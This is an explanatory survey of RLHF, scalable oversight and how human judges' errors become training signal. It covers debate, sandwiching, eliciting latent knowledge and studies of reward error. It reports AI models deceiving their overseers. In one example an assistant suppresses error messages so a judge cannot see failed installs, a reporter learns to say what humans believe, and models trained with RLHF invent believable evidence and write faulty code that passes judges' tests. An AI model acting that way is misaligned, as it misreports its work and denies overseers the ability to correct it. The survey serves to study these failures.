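# AI assistance for human judges of model answers, and the penalising of correct answers that are hard to check

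## Training a model on human comparisons of its answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's comparisons of its answers. People mark the better of the answers they compare, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training then shifts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. It works only as well as people can judge the answers. When questions are too hard for people to tell good answers from bad ones, training still shifts the model towards the answers they prefer.

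An obvious remedy is to give the judges help from a model, which can point out flaws, gather evidence or argue a side. Sometimes this is the same model whose answers they are judging. But the help can mislead, and judges can misread good help, so they may still reject a correct answer that is hard to check in favour of a wrong one that looks better. The model being trained then learns to avoid correct answers that are hard to check.

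### One round of RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole procedure OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. The contractors first wrote sample answers to users' requests, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. The contractors then compared the model's answers.

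The model receives a user's prompt and writes two answers, and a contractor, the judge, marks the better one. (InstructGPT's contractors ranked several answers at once, but two are enough to explain the method.) After collecting many thousands of these judgments, OpenAI trained a reward model on them. This is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers the contractors would probably prefer. The model under training then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI could then collect new comparisons of the updated model's answers and repeat the process.

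The comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts, and the final stage used another 31,000 without human labels. If the contractors tended to prefer short, confident answers, for example, the reward model could learn that preference from the comparisons and apply it to thousands of answers that no judge had read.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they even preferred a version with about a hundredth of the parameters to the full-size GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also brought in contractors who had supplied no training data, and their preferences were much the same. The model therefore probably hadn't just learned the tastes of a few individuals, but this check can't reveal mistakes that contractors in general make. A truthfulness benchmark provided some evidence beyond the contractors' preferences. InstructGPT's answers on it were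 truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3's.

### Two answers to one question

Suppose a user asks a model how to fix a program on a small device that adds up fifty million sensor readings, each slightly under 1. The total should be somewhat below fifty million, but it stops increasing at 16,777,216. The device's chip handles only 32-bit floating-point numbers, a compact format for decimals.

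The model writes two answers. The *carry answer* is correct and a page long. It explains that a 32-bit number has room for only about seven significant digits, so once the total is large enough, adding something smaller than 1 changes nothing. It fixes this with a second variable that keeps whatever the last addition lost and carries it into the next one. People who do numerical work know this method as compensated summation, but most other programmers have never seen it, and one line of the code looks like a mistake. That line subtracts the old total from the new total, then subtracts the number just added. In school algebra the result is always zero, but on the chip rounding can make it nonzero, and the method uses that result to recover what the addition lost.

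The three-line *rounding answer* is wrong, though it sounds sensible. According to it, tiny errors pile up over millions of additions, and the fix is to round each reading to two decimals first. With that change, the total would still stick at 16,777,216, because the lost digits come from the total, not the readings.

A contractor who programs a little has five minutes to compare the two answers. She can't run the code because the user pasted only a fragment of it. The carry answer is hard to check for her, meaning that she can't establish that it is correct with the time, skill and information she has. A numerical analyst could supply the ground truth, meaning the correct verdict, but she doesn't have one to consult, and she picks the rounding answer.

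She has made two errors, a false acceptance by preferring the wrong answer and a false rejection by turning down the correct one. These errors always occur together when a judge picks the wrong answer over the right one, but they can occur separately when a judge grades answers one at a time. A lenient contractor might pass both answers and commit only the false acceptance. A strict one who fails everything she can't follow would commit the false rejection, though she might well catch the rounding answer too. Such strictness looks careful, but the correct answers it rejects are the ones that are hardest to check.

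### Why judging looked like the easy part

RLHF assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states this assumption explicitly. People who can't sing can still notice a wrong note, which is some evidence for it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) adds that feedback is much easier to provide than demonstrations, and that the person giving it can be far from the best at the task. If this holds, a model can learn to outperform the people who train it.

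Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, compare answering and judging to two classes of problem in computer science, P and NP. A computer can solve problems in P quickly; for problems in NP, it can quickly check a proposed solution. Leike and colleagues give the example of a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding such a trip can take exponentially long with known methods, while checking a proposed trip only requires following it round. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it.

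The round trip is easy to check because the answer includes its own proof, but many answers don't. Leike and colleagues name yes-or-no questions as one exception. A bare "yes" gives the judge nothing to inspect, so she has to work out the problem herself. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. That helps only if the judge can follow the explanation. The carry answer's explanation takes up a whole page, which puts the contractor off.

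Claims that nothing better exists, or that nothing is wrong, are also hard to check. Irving and colleagues imagine someone who asks where to go on holiday and hears only "Alaska". Alaska may be fine, but the person can't tell from the answer whether a better destination exists. Similarly, a reviewer who has found no bug in a program can't be sure there is none, because a flaw may be too subtle for a person to notice.

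Human judges have biases, lack knowledge and face some questions that need more computation than a person can do, as Irving and Askell (2019) note in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They expect advanced systems to give answers that sound plausible but are wrong in ways that aren't obvious. This needs no intent to deceive, they point out, because a system trained on human verdicts might have no notion of truth apart from what people call best. Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that judges may lack time, attention or care and, more troublesome, that mistakes can be correlated across annotators. If five contractors erred independently, a majority vote would often still favour the carry answer. But all five learned the same school algebra, so all five see a line that comes to zero. More labels don't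 average out this systematic error, because the judges go wrong in the same direction on the same kind of answer.

Jan Leike, who had co-led the InstructGPT team, said in a July 2024 talk that hired people could still usually tell whether a chatbot's response was good. The talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024), is mostly about what to do when people can no longer tell.

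### Scalable oversight

The name for this problem, scalable oversight, comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), where it had the narrower meaning of making the best use of a limited amount of careful inspection. The paper gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, its reward would reflect how happy the user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so the designers use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The robot can then earn its reward by sweeping the mess under the rug.

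By 2022 the emphasis had moved from the judge's time to the judge's ability. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. This problem is harder because more time may not solve it. In an afternoon, the contractor might work out the strange line of code, but she would probably get nowhere with a proof in a field she has never studied.

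Three proposals from 2018 try to use models to extend the judge's ability. In debate, proposed by Irving and colleagues, two models argue before a human judge, who decides which gave the most true and useful information. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, proposes iterated amplification. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the model being trained, and combines the results into an answer. The model then learns from that answer. In recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, people train a model on a task they can judge, use it to help them judge a harder task, and repeat.

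None of the three papers tested its idea with a human judge in a training loop. The debate experiment used images of handwritten digits, with a small classifier as the judge. The amplification experiments used five algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-written program in place of the human. Leike and colleagues proposed a research direction and left open whether one assistant's mistakes would grow or shrink as it helped train the next.

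### Scoring non-experts against experts

Such ideas are hard to test on people, because the test needs a task that people can't judge without help, and on a task like that nobody can tell whether the help worked.

Sandwiching avoids this problem by choosing the judges to suit the task. Researchers look for a task where a model knows more than one group of people, the non-experts, and less than another, the experts. The non-experts work with the model and may not consult the experts or their writings. The experts mark the result only at the end. In the running example, the contractor would judge the two answers with an assistant's help, and the numerical analyst would then score her verdict. Bowman and colleagues want the non-experts eventually to succeed at the first attempt, without correction from the experts, because nobody could correct them if the model were stronger than any expert.

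Their own trial relaxed the design in two ways. Participants could only chat with a fixed model, not retrain it, and multiple-choice questions with known answers replaced the experts. One set of questions came from specialised exams. The other covered stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit. People using the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

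These results are encouraging, but the study was small, with 100 questions per task and five participants for each. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one participant per task who had done far better than the others without help (84% against 57% on the exams), because the experiment was meant to test people who knew less than the model. The results therefore describe only people who lacked the model's knowledge, and the study did not train a model on their verdicts.

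Leike's talk discusses sandwiching alongside outcome-based tests, such as running a piece of code to see what happens. He thinks neither will work forever, because at some point there will be no better experts to hire, and some outcomes, such as whether an agent's plan would harm somebody, shouldn't be tested by trying them.

### Where the helping model sits

In the most cautious arrangement, the assistant is a separate model and a person still makes the final judgment. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, describes a fact-checking assistant at Google DeepMind that runs searches and writes a report for human raters to read before they grade an answer. The aim is for the rater and assistant together to do better than either the rater alone or an automatic rater. Leike describes OpenAI's version, a critic trained to write down what is wrong with an answer, in this case bugs in code. A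 good critic would tell the contractor that rounding the readings leaves the total stuck, while a bad one would tell her that the strange line in the carry answer is redundant.

The assistant can also be the model being trained. Amplification works this way, and Leike and colleagues allow for it in recursive reward modelling, where all the agents may be copies of one another. The help then improves whenever the model does, but the model may miss the same problem in both its answer and its help. For example, a model that proposes rounding because it has missed how the total loses digits is unlikely to warn the judge about that loss.

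A model can also replace the human judge. This happens to some extent in all RLHF, since the reward model stands in for the contractors once it has learned from them. Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, goes further: people write principles, and a model applies them to produce the feedback. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) describes this as a shift from human feedback to AI feedback. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes the more modest claim that written principles can partly substitute for continuous human judgement. If the replacement model favours tidy answers as the contractor did, the carry answer still loses, and there is no longer a human judge who might have questioned that result.

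Human comparisons now play a smaller part in training than they did for InstructGPT. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (latest edition September 2026), divides post-training (the stages after a model has learned to predict text) into three methods. One is imitation of sample answers. Another is training on preferences, mainly through RLHF, and Lambert associates this method largely with style and with tastes that are hard to quantify. The newest is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks where a program can check the answer. If someone had supplied fifty million readings with a known total, such a program would have passed the carry answer and failed the rounding answer without a human judge. Questions without a test still need a judge, and judges are most likely to err on these. Lambert's book also covers AI feedback and rubrics,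 which are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt and applied by a model.

Assisted human judging is the least visible of these methods. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. This is limited evidence that laboratories don't use them, because, as Lambert remarks, large companies often keep their most advanced work private. Some judges also use AI assistance without any protocol. Casper and colleagues noted in 2023 that knowledge workers were increasingly handing their tasks to chatbots. If a contractor pastes both answers into a chatbot and submits its choice, the chatbot has replaced the human judge, but the dataset will still record the verdict as human.

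## How a judge's mistake becomes a training signal

The contractor preferred the rounding answer, which is wrong, to the carry answer, which is correct. One such mistake hardly matters among tens of thousands of verdicts. The harm depends on how often judges make the same mistake about the same kind of answer, and on the formula that turns their choices into reward.

### Pass or fail

The simplest formula gives an answer a reward of 1 if the judge approves it and 0 if she rejects it. Suppose, for illustration, that many contractors grade the two answers separately, and 35% of them approve the carry answer while 55% approve the rounding answer. The average reward is then 0.35 for the carry answer and 0.55 for the rounding answer. Training makes answers with higher rewards more likely, so it shifts the model towards the incorrect rounding answer.

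The false-rejection rate is the share of correct answers that judges reject, here 65%. The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that they approve, here 55%. The average reward is 1 minus the false-rejection rate for a correct answer, and the false-acceptance rate for a wrong one. Wrong answers therefore get more reward whenever the two rates add up to more than 1, and here they add up to 1.20. Strictness alone can't cause this, since a contractor who rejects 90% of correct answers but approves only 5% of wrong ones still favours the correct ones, though only by 0.05.

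Statisticians call 1 minus the two rates Youden's index, or *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one who does no better than chance, and negative for one whose verdicts favour wrong answers. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what each case does to a model trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. If *w* is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, then in their simplest version *w* changes at the rate

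−η × (*J* / σ) × *w*² × (1 − *w*)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the direction. If *J* is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is negative, they take over. The size of *J* affects only the speed, and a judge with a *J* of 0.5 needs roughly twice as much training as a perfect one. Rad and colleagues also trained a small model on Python problems while corrupting the rewards on purpose, and accuracy started to fall instead of rise at about the point they had predicted.

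This is an idealised result about automatic checkers, and it doesn't always hold. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in such checkers. In one study, a Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, even though *J* was still 0.4. In another, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections at the same *J*. The sign of *J* is therefore a good but fallible first guide to what training will do.

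A good average can also hide a negative *J*. Suppose judges have a *J* of 0.9 on nine questions out of ten and −0.2 on the tenth. Their average is 0.79, but the model still learns to get the tenth question wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found a mild case with a real set of program tests that let some faulty code through. The tests still distinguished correct code from faulty code on average, and training did not make the faulty code more common. But close to half of the mistaken reward went to real bugs, and those bugs were concentrated on particular tasks.

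### Comparisons

In RLHF judges usually compare answers instead of passing or failing them. To turn comparisons into numbers, the reward model normally relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that the probability of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

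Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a larger gap gives a more lopsided choice. Training the reward model runs this backwards, from the judges' choices to the rewards. If judges prefer the correct answer with probability *p*, the gap that fits their choices best is

reward of correct answer − reward of wrong answer = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

We can get a value for *p* from the contractors in the pass-or-fail example. Suppose each contractor privately passes or fails each answer, then picks the one that passed, tossing a coin if both pass or both fail. With approval rates of 35% for the carry answer and 55% for the other, they prefer the carry answer 40% of the time. The learned gap is then log(0.4/0.6), or −0.405, so the reward model scores the correct answer lower.

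A gap of −0.405 may not look like much, but training magnifies it. RLHF usually subtracts a penalty from the reward to stop the model from drifting too far from where it started. The penalty is a coefficient multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best the model can do under this penalty is to multiply the starting probability of each answer by e^(reward / coefficient) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. (Rad and colleagues derive the same formula for a single training step.) With only two possible answers, this becomes

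final odds of the correct answer = starting odds × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1 / coefficient)

With a coefficient of 1 and even starting odds, the model would end up giving the correct answer as often as judges prefer it. With a coefficient of 0.1, the formula raises the judges' odds to the tenth power. The table shows the effect, again with illustrative figures and even starting odds.

| Judges preferring the correct answer | Learned reward gap | Correct answers after training |
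|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.405 | 1.7% |
| 45% | −0.201 | 12% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 55% | 0.201 | 88% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 98% |

Raising the judges' accuracy from 40% to 55% takes the model from almost never being correct to being correct most of the time. Even modest help could therefore matter a great deal if it raises judges' accuracy above 50%. Misleading help is a concern for the same reason, because a drop from 55% to 45% does as much harm as the opposite change does good.

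Training can reverse the starting odds. A model that gave the carry answer 90% of the time before training would give it only about 13.5% of the time afterwards if 40% of judges preferred it.

Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly. A model can write far more than two answers, training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, and the reward model applies what it learns from one pair to similar answers. That last difference could make things worse, because a mistake about the carry answer can also lower the scores of similar correct answers.

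### Random and systematic error

Some mistakes do much less harm than these figures suggest. Suppose judges would prefer the correct answer 90% of the time, but tiredness makes them click the wrong button on one comparison in five. The correct answer then wins 74% of the recorded comparisons, and the reward gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05. The gap still favours the correct answer, and with the same penalty as in the table the model would end up almost always correct. Flipping a share *e* of the labels at random multiplies the distance between *p* and one half by 1 − 2*e*. This factor is positive when *e* is less than one half, so symmetric random error below that level can't change which answer wins.

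The contractors' mistake about the carry answer is systematic. It puts *p* below one half, which reverses the sign of the reward gap. More labels only make the estimate of the wrong gap more precise, and a majority vote makes the mistake more common. If each of five contractors independently prefers the carry answer 40% of the time, the majority will prefer it only 32% of the time.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested random and systematic errors separately. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the question or answer, such as a keyword or a format. During training, a model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones.

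One study trained small models to add and subtract decimals, which a program can check perfectly, and then deliberately added errors to the checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning without much effect on the final result. Systematically accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. In one run, the checker approved any answer that was close enough to the right number. By about step 50, the model was rewarded for nearly everything it wrote, so it had nothing left to learn from and its accuracy stalled.

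In two other runs, the checker approved any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and then mostly did the sum correctly, though its accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained with a perfect checker. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text with an arbitrary number where the output should be, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. Egashira and colleagues point out that the checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker at first accepted very few wrong answers, because the model learned to produce the kind of wrong answer it accepted.

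These were artificial errors in an arithmetic checker, so the numbers are weak evidence about people. The difference between the two words probably applies to human judges too. A judge who likes a confident opening does limited harm, because a correct answer can also open confidently. A preference for short, familiar fixes does more harm on the sensor question, where that kind of fix is wrong.

### Does a false rejection only withhold reward?

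Some researchers treat false rejection, where a checker marks a valid answer as wrong, as the milder of the two errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes false rejection as "depriving the agent of learning signal". Gupta and Joshi also write that it removes signal without rewarding wrong behaviour, though they add that losing signal has a downside. This view sounds reasonable, since an answer with a reward of 0 has earned nothing.

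However, GRPO does not use the raw reward. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each one. Suppose that the model writes four correct answers and the judge approves the first three but can't follow the fourth. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.75. The first three answers score +0.25 each and the fourth scores −0.75. Training then makes the fourth answer less likely, just as it would if the answer were wrong. (These are the scores in a variant of GRPO that only subtracts the average. The original also divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes the last score −1.73.)

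The penalty for a rejected answer grows as the judge approves more of the other answers in its group. If she approves 15 answers out of 16, the rejected one scores −0.94, or −3.87 in the original version. So a correct answer is penalised most when it is the only one in its group that the judge can't check.

The claim does hold in some cases. If the judge rejects every answer in the group, they all score 0 and nothing changes. Some algorithms also multiply each update by the raw reward, so a rejected answer, which scores 0, gets no update of its own. Even so, its probability falls when the approved answers become more likely, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Comparisons have no neutral outcome, because a judge who prefers the rounding answer lowers the carry answer's reward relative to it.

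When a judge rejects a correct answer, training moves the model towards whatever the judge approved, which may also be correct, so the false rejection doesn't teach the model any particular mistake. Egashira and colleagues saw this when their checker rejected correct answers that contained a certain formatting symbol. The model first stopped using the symbol and then learned arithmetic almost as well as it would have with a perfect checker. Gupta and Joshi report that when they rejected correct answers in English, the model began answering in Chinese.

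The model could easily drop the symbol because the answer didn't need it, but the carry answer does need its strange line. On the sensor question, the model might still switch to adding the readings in batches of a thousand and then adding the batch totals, which avoids the stall, is easier to follow and loses only a little accuracy. For other questions, every correct answer may be hard to check, and then the model can only switch to a wrong answer or one vague enough for the judge to accept.

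Reversing the damage later may also be slow. A model can't learn from an answer it never writes, and in Rad and colleagues' equations progress is slowest when almost all of a model's answers are right or almost all are wrong. If the model that training left with 1.7% correct answers had a perfect judge from then on, their formula implies that it would at first improve more than fifty times more slowly than a model that started with half its answers correct. This estimate is rough because it combines two simplified calculations.

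### Reporting what is true or what the labeller will say

The discussion so far has covered only how a model moves towards one answer or another. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask what a capable model would learn in general from people who sometimes get the answer wrong.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions, and people choose the actions whose predicted video looks good. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a convincing fake. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense have worked out that the diamond will be gone. People therefore add a "reporter", which reads the system's internal workings and answers questions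 such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer.

This training could produce two very different reporters. The first, the direct translator, translates what the system has worked out into human terms. The second, the human simulator, predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. The two agree whenever the labeller is right. When a convincing fake sits on the pedestal, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

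If the labellers make no mistakes, the two reporters do equally well in training, and nobody can tell in advance which one will result. Labelling mistakes give the human simulator an advantage. Suppose the labellers get 20 of 1,000 cases wrong. A perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches 980 and is marked wrong on the 20 cases where it was right and the labellers weren't. The same applies when a judge compares answers. On the sensor question, a model that correctly explains why the total stalls gets a lower reward than one that predicts what a contractor with five minutes will like.

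Christiano and colleagues looked for ways round the problem and then tried to find a flaw in each one. For example, one person could operate the vault, try to fool the others, and label the cases herself, since she knows what she did. This works against a reporter that copies an ordinary observer, but the reporter could imitate a more thorough observer who checks for every trick the operator might have thought of. They found a similar flaw in letting people use AI assistance, including debate and amplification. Better labels would remove many of the mistakes that favour the human simulator, but would still not make training favour the direct translator.

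The most obvious objection is that the argument shows only what could happen. Christiano and colleagues don't really dispute this. They count a training method as a failure if they can describe one plausible case in which it goes wrong, without estimating how likely that case is. They even find it plausible at first sight that training would produce the direct translator, because the system has already interpreted the scene and may only have to put that interpretation into words. They also assume that both the system and the people reason with tidy networks of probabilities. They admit this is unrealistic, but doubt that a messier system would be easier to make honest.

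"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives several replies to the more specific point about mistaken labels, which it treats as the easier part of the problem. If training has some built-in tendency towards the direct translator, a small number of bad labels shouldn't overturn it. A method that needs only 10,000 examples can cope with any error rate well below one in 10,000. Researchers could also look for the few labels that have an unusually large influence on the reporter, then recheck or discard them. They could penalise only answers that a person is confident are wrong, and have a critic point out how the person might be mistaken, so that she withholds judgement instead of guessing. The paper warns that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might be able to make people doubt anything.

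The Alignment Research Center later ran a prize competition for further ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes one group of proposals that tries to recognise the human simulator from its internal activity. A reporter that predicts what people will believe has to do much of the same reasoning as they do. Its internal activity should therefore help a second model predict human behaviour, and training could penalise the reporter for that.

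All of these replies are easier to apply when mistakes are rare and scattered. They offer less protection when 60% of judges confidently prefer the wrong answer, because the mistaken labels are then the majority and the honest answer looks like the outlier.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

A judge who reasons well can still mislead training if she sees only part of what the model did. This is common when a model browses the web or runs commands, because the user often sees only a summary or a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. The judge in the paper sees part of the events, forms a belief about the rest, and estimates how well things went. Her choice between two attempts follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with her estimates in place of the true values. Ordinary RLHF treats her choices as if they were based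 on the true values, so the model learns to make its work look as good as possible to her.

Lang and colleagues measure two ways in which her estimate can be off. Overestimation is the amount by which she rates a piece of work above its true value, and underestimation is the amount by which she rates it below. They then compare a trained model with a reference model, usually the best possible one, and define two kinds of failure:

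- **Deceptive inflation:** the trained model causes more overestimation on average than the reference, and its work looks better to the judge.
- **Overjustification:** the trained model causes less underestimation on average than the reference, but its work is truly worse.

In their example of deceptive inflation, an assistant has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package that runs on top of it. If the CUDA installation fails, an error appears in the log that the judge reads. The assistant can add a short instruction to its command to discard error messages. The judge then sees nothing about CUDA in the log and can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install it.

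Suppose a visible failure is worth −4, a hidden failure is worth −5 because it is harder to repair, and not trying is worth 0. If the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log hides a failure, she rates the log at −0.5 (10% of −5). This is higher than the −4 for a visible failure, so the assistant learns to hide its errors, even though hiding them makes things worse. She would rate the visible failure higher only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above 80%.

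Too much suspicion causes the other failure. In the second example, the assistant has to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful installation normally writes nothing to the log, and a suspicious judge takes the lack of output to mean that the assistant skipped the job. The assistant learns to switch on detailed logging to prove that it did the work, even though the judge would prefer not to read the pages of output this produces. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with an advisor proving how much work got done, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

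Suppose that the same events always produce the same log, that the model that looks best to the judge is not truly the best, and that the truly best model does not look best. The paper proves that the model that looks best must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the truly best one. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. In small simulations of the two examples, the learned behaviour switched at or close to the levels of suspicion that the theory predicted.

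The judge in this analysis is idealised. Lang and colleagues concede that real people don't choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, but they call the assumption optimistic and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. They also note that a judge who knew exactly how the model behaves, and reasoned perfectly about it, would rate it correctly even if she saw nothing. Nobody has that knowledge, but a judge who has learned about the hidden errors will at least be more suspicious of a log that shows none.

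Their main proposal is to give the training process a model of what the judge believes when she sees a given log, and use it to infer her values from her choices. They tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. It produced the best behaviour in three, though they put one of those down to luck. In the fourth, the assistant went on hiding errors, because a successful CUDA installation looks the same to the judge whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The training process therefore can't infer from her choices how she would value the two separately, however much data it has. The method also requires knowing what each judge believes, though small errors in that knowledge cause only small errors in the result when her choices contain enough information.

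Lang and colleagues suggest two other remedies that don't depend on modelling anyone's beliefs. One is to let judges see everything in a small share of cases, at a higher cost, and to mix those verdicts with the ones based on a partial view. The other is to let the judge ask the model what happened outside her view. This works only if the model reports what it did rather than what she is likely to believe, and getting it to do so is the problem Christiano and colleagues left open.

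## Evidence that judges misgrade answers and that training learns from it

Most of the error rates in the last section were made up for illustration. To measure real ones, researchers need questions with known answers, and to see how training changes them, they need people to judge the same model before and after training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues did both in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using 150 hours of human judging. After RLHF, people approved the models' answers more often, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct.

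### Judging the same model before and after RLHF

The first task was reading comprehension, using passages from the QuALITY dataset that averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). For each question, the model chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. The second task was to write Python programs for problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

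During training, Wen and colleagues used three automatic rewards in place of human judges. Two were reward models for the reading task. The "task-specific" one was trained on verdicts that people gave, without a time limit, on arguments about QuALITY questions. The "general" one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programming. Judges in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the third reward went to programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This crude rule matched human verdicts almost as well as the judges matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

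In the final test, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers to reading questions, and 10 students with Python experience judged programs. Wen and colleagues had hired more judges but dropped those who were careless, cheated or blindly agreed with the model. The reading judges had three minutes per question and could see the passage. The programming judges had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. The judges didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

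The false-acceptance rates in the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both times, so they can't have risen just because the model failed on different questions.

| Task and reward | Judges' error rate | False-acceptance rate | Answers approved | Correct answers rejected (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 points | +4.8 points |
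| Reading, general | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 points | −1.0 point |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 points | about 0 |

False acceptances rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points in programming. Wen and colleagues did not measure the false-rejection rate, but their other figures allow a rough estimate of how false rejections changed. A false acceptance raises both the error rate and the approval rate, while a false rejection raises the error rate and lowers the approval rate. So if the share of correct answers stays the same, the change in false rejections as a share of all answers is half the difference between the change in the error rate and the change in the approval rate. With the task-specific reward, this is (15.6 − 6.0) / 2, or 4.8 points. In the other two cases it is close to zero.

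There is little sign that RLHF made correct answers easier to recognise, and in one case it may have made them harder to recognise. Lang and colleagues expected from their theory that if a model looks better to judges without being correct more often, false acceptances must rise, false rejections must fall, or both. They note that this study shows only the rise in false acceptances, but they think a larger one, with more models and tasks, would eventually show the fall in false rejections as well.

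An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. Assuming about half of the answers were correct, Youden's *J* fell from 0.14 to −0.17 in that case, so another round of training on these judges' verdicts would favour wrong answers. With the general reward, *J* fell from 0.18 to 0.04.

Between 71% and 90% of judges made more errors after the model was trained, depending on the task and reward, so a few easily fooled judges can't explain the results. The judges also tried at least as hard as before. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with ground truth as the reward. Those models were correct more often, and their wrong answers misled people far less.

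Before RLHF, the reading model's wrong answers were often easy to spot, for instance because they started by defending one option and ended up defending the other. After RLHF, the model defended one option throughout and invented more believable evidence. In programming, the model's faulty programs typically failed the first test a judge wrote before RLHF, but afterwards they could pass all of the judge's tests. One program written after RLHF passed every test the judge tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the pre-RLHF model's attempt at the same problem.

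The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Judges who couldn't follow the logic relied on their own simple tests and approved the program when it passed. The contractor in the sensor example had no test to run, so she rejected the answer she couldn't follow. Code that is hard to read can therefore lead judges to approve a wrong answer or reject a correct one, depending on what they do when they can't follow it.

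A probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, did not help either. When Wen and colleagues tried one on the model trained with RLHF, it was little better than guessing. A similar probe had been almost perfect at spotting faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

### How realistic was the training?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this study and found serious problems in its code. The two reward models for the reading task were given only the question, the two options and the argument to be scored. Without the story, they had no way to reward correctness. The model being trained was given only the first 482 tokens of the story. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the originals, it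 judged that 86% to 89% of them lacked the information needed to answer the question. Training under these conditions can make a model more convincing but can't teach it to answer correctly.

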